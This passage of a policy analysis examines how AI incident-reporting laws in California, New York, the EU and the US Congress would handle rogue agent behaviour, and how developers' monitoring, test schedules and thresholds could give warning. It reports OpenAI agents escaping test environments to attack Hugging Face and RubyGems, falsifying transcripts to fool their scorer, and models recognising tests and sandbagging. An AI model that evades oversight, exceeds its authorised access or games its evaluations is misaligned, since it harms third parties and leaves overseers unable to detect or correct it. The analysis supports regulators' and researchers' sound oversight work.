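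The FRONTIER Act narrows the gap by also counting spending. A developer would be classed as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The next tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and about five companies would reach it, according to the commentary. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue would still owe only the basic duties, however much it spent.

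### Designation by capability

Moran's bill uses neither proxy. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that meet them. The Secretary would give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading oversight or helping someone build a weapon. This approach could cover a small, efficient model, as well as a company that fine-tunes someone else's model past the threshold. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 also targets systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

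Moran wants developers to report dangerous capabilities, but only developers of designated models would have to, so someone would already need to know what a model can do before the duty applied. A company unknown to Commerce would not have to report anything until Commerce learned about it some other way.

The EU avoids most of these problems by combining a computation threshold with designation. The threshold is a simple first screen that catches models automatically, and designation then corrects its mistakes. The American laws also use a computation threshold but have no designation process to correct it.

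### Registration

Registration gives the authority a list of developers, though it doesn't define who is covered. On 10 November 2026 New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The filing names the company's main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years or whenever the facts change materially. The state publishes the list without the contacts and divides the cost of running the scheme among the listed developers.

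The section gives the office no express power to refuse a filing, although the requirement resembles a licence. The specific penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue even for the smallest company covered. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may also act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how.

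Companies also have to put themselves on the list, since the law names none of them, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. Outsiders can estimate a company's revenue much more easily than its training computation. Still, having a contact at each company could be enough to justify the list. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's public report of an intruder and OpenAI's public statement that the agents were its own. An authority with a contact at every large developer could have asked them all in an afternoon whether the agents were theirs.

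### Before release

A law that applied only to released models would not have covered most of the events of 2026, since OpenAI's escapes in May, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's visa applications all arose during training or tests. As the Canary Institute argues in its commentary, the most capable models at any moment are usually ones that companies have not yet released.

| Measure | Training and testing | Internal use | Release |
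|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Incident reports | Incident reports; large developers also send risk summaries, normally every three months | Transparency report at or before release |
| Moran's bill | Reports within seven days, with an exception for some behaviour that a test set out to provoke | Reports within seven days | Reports within seven days |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports; the Commerce Department could suspend development | Large developers' safety frameworks must cover it; the department could suspend it | Transparency report |
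| EU AI Act | Uncertain for models not meant for the market | Uncertain for the same models | Full duties |

Illinois' law has requirements similar to California's, according to The Paypers. The EU's Act applies to models that a company places on the market and exempts research and testing before then. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the duties for the riskiest models as lasting for the model's whole life, but it is unclear whether those duties apply to a model that will never reach the market.

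The state laws cover unreleased models, though some of their wording leaves room for dispute. New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes handing it over mainly for evaluation, so companies don't have to publish a report each time they hire a tester. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that a model partway through its first training run doesn't yet qualify. New York partly addresses this by counting as a developer anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed that threshold.

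An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the final version only requires developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Nobody else outside the company can read the summaries, so outside scrutiny depends on that office reading them closely.

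### Parties other than developers

Sometimes someone other than the developer sees the danger first. Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and the state laws put no reporting duty on the laboratory. Requiring evaluators to report everything directly to the authority would conflict with their confidentiality agreements, and developers might respond by hiring fewer of them. A milder rule would require evaluators to tell the developer at once, and to tell the authority only if the developer misses its own reporting deadline.

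Cloud providers know which customers use enormous amounts of computation. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, defined a "covered data center" as one that can perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a centre could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed. Reports from the owners would give a regulator a way to find developers that had not registered. But a provider sees very little of what a customer's model does, and a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

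Deployers, the organisations that use models, hold the records of what an agent did on their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines for organisations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN. Guidelines are a modest step, but a deployer must know which agents it is running to comply with a reporting duty.

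Publishers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can neither see what people do with a model after publication nor take it back, so the useful time to impose a duty on them is just before publication. New York law counts publishing weights as deployment, and under the FRONTIER Act's definitions it is a change that can call for a new risk assessment.

Whoever modifies the model afterwards is harder to cover. The Commission's guidelines generally make a modifier responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. But Gade and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Moran's test, which depends on whether the modified model meets the capability threshold, fits that case better.

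### How wide to go

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York is wrong to base coverage on training computation, because an agent's risk depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed, none of which training computation measures. They also point out that the original developer of an open model can't see incidents involving it, so they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from developer to deployer.

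The most worrying evidence Matias and Zhang cite is from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, which adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments. The demonstration shows that a dangerous capability exists outside the big laboratories, but it doesn't show how often such incidents happen outside research. Part of their point is that nobody is collecting the reports that would show this.

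The argument against wide coverage is that important reports would be lost among unimportant ones. American banks, casinos, securities firms and money transfer businesses must report suspicious transactions. They face penalties for missing one and almost none for reporting too many, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' own lobby group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the institute has an interest in a low number and investigators also search old reports without telling the bank. Still, an AI office with a small staff could not read a thousandth of that volume. Wide coverage would also burden small firms the most relative to their size, since a startup with six employees has no compliance department.

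Both sides can get most of what they want if the duty requires less when it covers more developers. Frontier developers, who are few, can report near misses and test results. Everyone else could be required to report only a short list of severe events, such as an agent copying itself to machines outside its operator's control. They would fill in a simple form and would not have to write a framework. For reports outside these duties, New York already has a partial voluntary channel. Its law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, although the office only "may" review these reports, whereas it must review those from developers.

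## Specifying what developers must monitor

To be enforceable, a monitoring rule must specify what must be measured, how often and by whom, and what result counts as a warning. If a law only told developers to watch for danger, an inspector would have almost no way to show that a company had failed to do so. A more specific rule might require an outside evaluator to run a named set of hacking tasks on a developer's strongest model every three months, and treat a score above 50% as a warning. An inspector could then check compliance by asking for the test records.

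### What to measure

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could usefully give governments, including planned training runs, statistics on how customers use a model, near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) concentrates on models that companies use internally. It adds signs that a model is avoiding oversight or acquiring resources, and security failures such as model theft. Most of these proposals fall under the first four rows of the table, and the fifth row comes from the EU's code of practice.

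| What to watch | Example of a measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes | Testers may not get the model's best performance |
| Behaviour in training and internal use | Attempts to reach the internet against the rules, per million agent runs | The count depends on how good the developer's monitoring is |
| Misuse after release | Accounts closed each month for attempted cyber attacks | Nobody can watch the use of a downloaded open model |
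| Security | Copies of model weights sent to unapproved machines | A skilled thief may set off no alert |
| Automation of AI research | Time a standard research project takes with and without AI | Companies have little practice in measuring it |

Capability tests can give the earliest warning, since a model may be able to do something dangerous long before it or anyone else tries. They don't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Records of its behaviour in training are better for that, and the first signs of the Hugging Face attack were of this kind. Misuse after release comes later still, but it can also give warning, since small crimes committed with a model may precede a large one. At a July 2026 meeting of companies that had signed the EU's code, the AI Office explained how analysing real-world use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth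 GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Automation of AI research matters because it could speed up everything else. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, every other capability may grow faster, and each warning will come with less time to spare. But the obvious measure, the share of work that AI does, can mislead. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team's overall speed rises by a factor of

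1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

so a company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code while its research runs less than twice as fast.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them aren't reliable either. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to require timed projects.

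### What California and the EU require now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The EU's equivalent is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

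| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | Whatever its own framework sets out | Four named risks (weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation) and any others it identifies |
| How often | Summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | At chosen points in development, before release, then normally every six months for its most capable models |
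| Who measures | The developer, which must describe its use of outsiders | The developer and, with some exceptions, an independent evaluator |
| Threshold | Set by the developer | Measurable tiers set by the developer, at least one of them not yet reached |

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the statute sets no minimum number of assessments and names no tests. The developer can also choose a different schedule by writing to the office. The developer's own framework has to fill those gaps, so its testing duties depend on what it promises there. A company that promises monthly tests, for example, has to run them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this criticism. It describes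 the law as holding developers to their own commitments and argues that transparency alone is not enough.

The case for California's approach rests on two facts: developers know their own models best, and any test written into a statute would soon be out of date. But if every company picks its own thresholds, the state can't compare them or easily tell a safe company from one that set its threshold high.

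The EU code also lets developers choose their thresholds, but it has much more detailed requirements for measurement. Signatories run quick tests at "trigger points" they set in advance, such as a date, an amount of training computation or when a model gains access to new tools. For the full assessment before release, the code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk but doesn't require a number for it. Developers must describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

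For each risk with tiers, signatories also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution and explain their assumptions. METR (2025) published a sample framework with a section for these estimates. No American state law has an equivalent. The AI Office can check the forecasts later, and a company whose models keep passing tiers earlier than it predicted probably doesn't understand what drives their progress. But signatories promise only "best efforts" to gather the information behind the forecasts, which weakens the commitment.

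### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August 2026, a month after OpenAI identified its own agents as the Hugging Face intruders, it asked California to amend SB 53. The changes it proposed, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. OpenAI also asked for stronger security to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

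The word "could" is valuable because it would make developers look for conduct that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The rest of the definition is narrow, since conduct must meet both conditions and both concern third parties. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, because the agents got past another company's defences and took private code. Anthropic's visa applications probably would not, because the model used a public website. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another on an internal server in May would count only on a generous reading of "could", even though they were among the earliest signs of trouble.

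The quoted sentence also covers only monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring in June, and its staff let the test continue after an alert. A monitoring duty would add little unless the law also listed findings that staff must report to their superiors or outside the company. A simpler indicator would be any system access that the developer had not authorised, whoever owns the system. It would produce more alerts, most of them minor, but it would have covered the agents' internet access in May.

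### How often to test

A capability test gives useful warning only if the developer runs it often enough. If a capability doubles every d months, the time left before it becomes dangerous is

lead time = d × log₂(danger level / present level)

Suppose the capability must grow eightfold to reach the danger level and doubles every four months. That takes three doublings, which gives 12 months of warning. A company that tests every January would find its model at an eighth of the danger level one year and at the danger level the next, with no time left to prepare. If the capability actually doubles every three months, it reaches the danger level in October and is at twice that level by January.

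The alarm therefore has to go off well below the danger level. If safeguards take L months to prepare and the developer tests every I months, then

alarm level = danger level × 2^(−(L + I)/d)

If preparation takes six months, tests run every three months and capability doubles every four months, the alarm should be set at 2^(−9/4), or about 21% of the danger level. With annual tests, it would have to be set at about 4%, where many harmless models would trigger it. Google used the same reasoning to set its alert threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

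The formula suits quantities that can double, such as the length of task a model can complete, but not percentage scores, because a model that scores 80% on a test isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%. Capability also tends to jump when a company finishes training a new model, which is a reason to schedule tests by computation as well as by date. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for instance, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of other improvements. Mehta would use a period that matches how fast capabilities double, from weeks to a few quarters, and have controls tighten as soon as a single test result exceeds a declared threshold.

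Poor testing also shortens lead time. If testers find only half of what a model can do, they lose one doubling, which is four of the twelve months of lead time. The European Commission's code requires a safety margin to account for weak testing and for improvements after the test.

### False alarms

Suppose developers carry out 200 assessments a year, and 2 of the 200 models are truly dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it produces

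- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alarms
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

That makes about 12 alarms a year, of which about 15% (1.8 / 11.7) are real. A regulator that believed every alarm would therefore be wrong about most of them, even though the test gives the right answer in about 95% of assessments.

Twelve alarms a year is still few enough to investigate. If a second test with the same error rates follows each alarm, about 1.6 real alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so roughly three-quarters are real. However, the two tests together catch 81% of dangerous models instead of 90%. The EU code uses a similar sequence, with quick tests during development that can lead to a full assessment. The gain disappears if both tests make the same mistakes, which could happen because a model that has learned to hide an ability from the first test may well hide it from the second.

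Nobody knows the tests' real error rates, because nobody has a set of models known to be catastrophically dangerous to try them on. One substitute is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a bad trait. A regulator could slip some among the models that evaluators examine and count how many the evaluators catch. The code lists model organisms among its evaluation methods but doesn't require anyone to use them this way.

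### The early warning reports of carmakers

American carmakers have filed early warning reports since 2003 under the TREAD Act of 2000. Congress passed the Act after a series of Firestone tyre failures, many on Ford Explorers. The government eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

Every quarter, a large carmaker sends the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) details of each claim or notice that blames a death or injury on a possible defect. It also sends counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of faults from dealers, company staff and others. The carmaker divides the counts by model, year and roughly two dozen broad component categories, such as steering or air bags, and attaches copies of many of the field reports. Small manufacturers mostly report only deaths. NHTSA's analysts look for unusual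 patterns, partly with statistical tests, and refer suspicious ones to colleagues who decide whether to investigate.

These leading indicators failed badly in the case of the General Motors ignition switch, even though warranty claims can rise long before anyone dies. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General investigated why NHTSA had missed the defect. Its report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), links the defect to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries, while The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* gives at least 124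 deaths.

NHTSA received data on the switch as early as 2003, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. In 2007, NHTSA staff considered a pattern of GM air bags failing to inflate and decided against an investigation.

The reports were part of the problem. NHTSA's guidance to carmakers was vague, and without standards for sorting the data the reports were "ultimately of little use", in the words of Gardner Web's *Audit Takes NHTSA to Task*. A car that stalled because its switch had slipped might count as an electrical, engine or air bag fault, so one defect could look like several small ones. The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that the agency had no effective way to verify that reports were complete. Honda, which NHTSA later fined, had left out 1,729 deaths and injuries over 11 years.

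The rest of the problem was that NHTSA's staff saw that air bags were failing but didn't identify the ignition switch as the cause. By 2007 the agency had a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash that pointed to the switch. The data contained the warning in this case, but the audit started from a known failure, so it can't show how many other defects the reports helped to find.

An AI authority would face the same difficulty if a developer's quarterly summary recorded only "14 control failures". Categories should describe what happened, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, and the count should come with some of the raw records. The EU code requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but if a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, five samples will include it only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5). The AI Office can ask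 for more samples, and should do so routinely. Developers must also supply any record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, though they decide which records do.

### How AI indicators fail

A test stops giving warning once models can solve nearly all of it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated the company's current cyber tests. It solved close to 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. The automated tests of AI research ability were mostly saturated too, so the company also surveyed 16 of its own staff. None thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which makes the survey a poor substitute for a test.

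A statute that named Cybench would by then have required developers to report the same near-perfect score for every new model. The law should instead name the capability and let an agency or a code choose the test. It could also require the developer to have a harder test ready once its best model scores above, say, 70% on the current one.

Models can also recognise tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human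 comparison group and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit.

A model that recognises a test can distort the result by behaving better than it would elsewhere, or by deliberately doing worse on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If half of the dangerous models in the earlier example successfully hide their ability, the test catches 45% of all the dangerous models instead of 90%, and only about 8% of its alarms are real. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

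The European Commission's code requires signatories to use methods that minimise sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. One such method is further training that draws out hidden abilities. Records of real work help more, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. This is the best argument for monitoring training and internal use, as OpenAI proposes. Agents may try to fool that monitoring too, as the Hugging Face attackers hoped to fool their scorer.

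Developers have reasons to choose flattering measures. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the mean. Companies want low scores on tests of danger, and choosing the lowest of many runs would work equally well there.

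Composite measures have their own loopholes. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by the evaluator's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2. He calls these weights placeholders, and would discount hours that repeat earlier work, because otherwise a developer could raise its total by paying for cheap, repetitive work. Another of his measures multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and by its reach into other systems. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it looks almost harmless by this measure. The models that attacked Hugging Face would have looked the same way before they escaped. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach.

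A drafter can make it much harder for developers to report test results selectively by requiring them to file a test plan in advance and report every run, including those they abandon. An outside body should choose some of the tests and keep them secret until the day of testing. Developers would still set most of their own thresholds under SB 53 and the EU code, but they could no longer run a test ten times and report only the lowest score.

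## Defining what must be reported

Monitoring detects far more unusual events than any regulator could review, so a reporting law has to define which ones must be reported. Existing definitions combine up to four elements: an event, a cause, a harm and a link to an AI model. Each added element excludes some events. For example, "a model escaped its test environment" covers the Hugging Face attack, but adding "and injured someone" would exclude it.

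### The state laws

SB 53 requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
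- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

An incident falls into the second category only if it passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyber attack that cost $900 million and hurt nobody would not qualify. A foreign state's theft of the most capable model in California would not qualify either, until someone was injured.

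California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's text easily supports that conclusion for the first three categories. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception category is more arguable. Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool OpenAI's scorer. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the attack demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Seven hundred agents jointly attacking a company seems like decent evidence that it did, but OpenAI could reply that the attack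 revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. In proposed amendments to SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, says no developer can make this judgement with confidence. The amendments were published alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the article in which Herbosch judged the attack reportable in the EU.

The attack's link to a frontier model is also somewhat uncertain. LawAI points out that public data do not show whether the internal model behind most of the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

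New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's definition, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar to California's. The attack would probably fall below the threshold in all three states.

Earlier bills had a lower threshold. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 both covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original draft. The older wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

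In September, Newsom ordered a review that would extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

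### The lawsuit over the attack

OpenAI still faces a lawsuit over an event that, by the state's reading, it had no duty to report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims by California's attorney general. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other people's systems. He also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. In the article's account, neither claim is based on a failure to file an incident report.

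The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total about $400,000. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more to the company. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

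### The EU's "serious incident"

The reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act concerns general-purpose models, but the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers only malfunctions and other incidents of AI systems. In the Act's terms, a model is a component, and a system is the working product built around it. The drafters first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose. They added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but never adapted the definition.

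Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has complained about the confusion. The causal test is fairly broad, since an indirect link is enough. Under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when a provider sees a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

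The harm element is harder to establish for the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. The tests in the draft guidance for high-risk systems are how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. These don't fit stolen code, because the owner still has it. California avoided this problem by defining property as "tangible or intangible".

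The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the code of practice has similar wording. This could mean only attacks on a model, but one of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and LawAI infers from it that breaches by the model count too. That seems right, because the duty is meant to tell the AI Office about risks it can't see for itself. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

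It is also unclear whether the incident falls within the Act's scope, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's indirect involvement is enough to trigger the reporting duty, and that the report would then have to cover the internal model too. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

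OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack. That doesn't show it was required to, since a company may report a doubtful case out of caution. The Commission encourages such reports by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

Another example from LawAI shows how uncertain the reporting duty is. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence. Publicity may also be a factor, since Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents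 were responsible, but two cases are too few to tell.

### The federal guidance and Moran's bill

NIST, the NSA and CISA took a different approach in their voluntary guidance of October 2026, which covers "control incidents". AI agents cause a control incident when they take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a conventional cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. A "control near-miss" is an event in which a control incident was imminent or "reasonably foreseeable" but did not occur.

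This definition covers incidents that cause no harm, and it extends beyond hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised use of physical machinery. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the definition, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets inside an isolated environment, but they attacked a real company outside it.

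The "uninstructed" element is more awkward. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. That definition suits research into whether models depart from their tasks unprompted, but it is less suitable for early warning because a hijacked agent can do just as much damage. Investigators may also need weeks to find out who instructed the agent, and a developer should not have to know that before it reports.

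Moran's bill doesn't make reporting depend on harm either, because it lists dangerous behaviours and capabilities. It has an exception for behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI might have tried to use that exception because the test was about hacking, but the test was not designed to provoke an attack on another company. A larger obstacle to applying the bill is that the Commerce Department would first have had to designate the model.

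| Definition | Harm required | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for deception | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably not |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Similar | Probably not | Probably not |
| Article 3(49), read literally | Serious harm of a listed type | Probably not | Probably not |
| Article 3(49), with the Commission's guidelines | A serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Probably; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Unclear; OpenAI did not report |
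| Federal guidance | None | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, if uninstructed, but voluntary |
| Moran's bill | None | Probably, for a designated model | Probably, for a designated model |

### Harm, near misses and capabilities

A legislature can define a reportable event by harm done, harm narrowly avoided, or a dangerous capability found. Harm done is the most common choice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also define an AI incident by consequences such as physical injury or loss of property. Harm is relatively easy to prove, and a company can hardly claim it didn't know a death was important. But a duty to report only harm done gives no warning of the first catastrophe.

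A capability finding gives the most warning. Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came before anyone had used the model in a major attack. LawAI wants large developers in California to tell the state when they conclude that a model has a dangerous capability or will probably acquire one. But a developer discovers a capability only if it tests for it, so this duty needs to be paired with compulsory tests. Otherwise, a careless company would have nothing to report.

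Near misses show how models behave in practice and how well safeguards work, without anyone being hurt. GovAI recommends making them reportable, along with incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that important safety failures could otherwise occur without triggering any duty to report them or share the lessons. Few governments collect reports of near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

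Requiring reports of lesser incidents also lets a regulator detect rising risk sooner. Suppose that agents escape from their test environments 40 times a year and that one escape in 1,000 causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 4% a year, or one every 25 years on average. If escapes double to 80 a year, that chance doubles to about 8%. A regulator that counted only catastrophes would probably see nothing for years, but one that counted escapes would notice the increase within a year, because chance alone usually moves a count of 40 by only about six.

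The nuclear industry failed to learn from a near miss that preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company didn't pass the warning to other plants. Eighteen months later, the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted.

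### Are near misses countless and vague?

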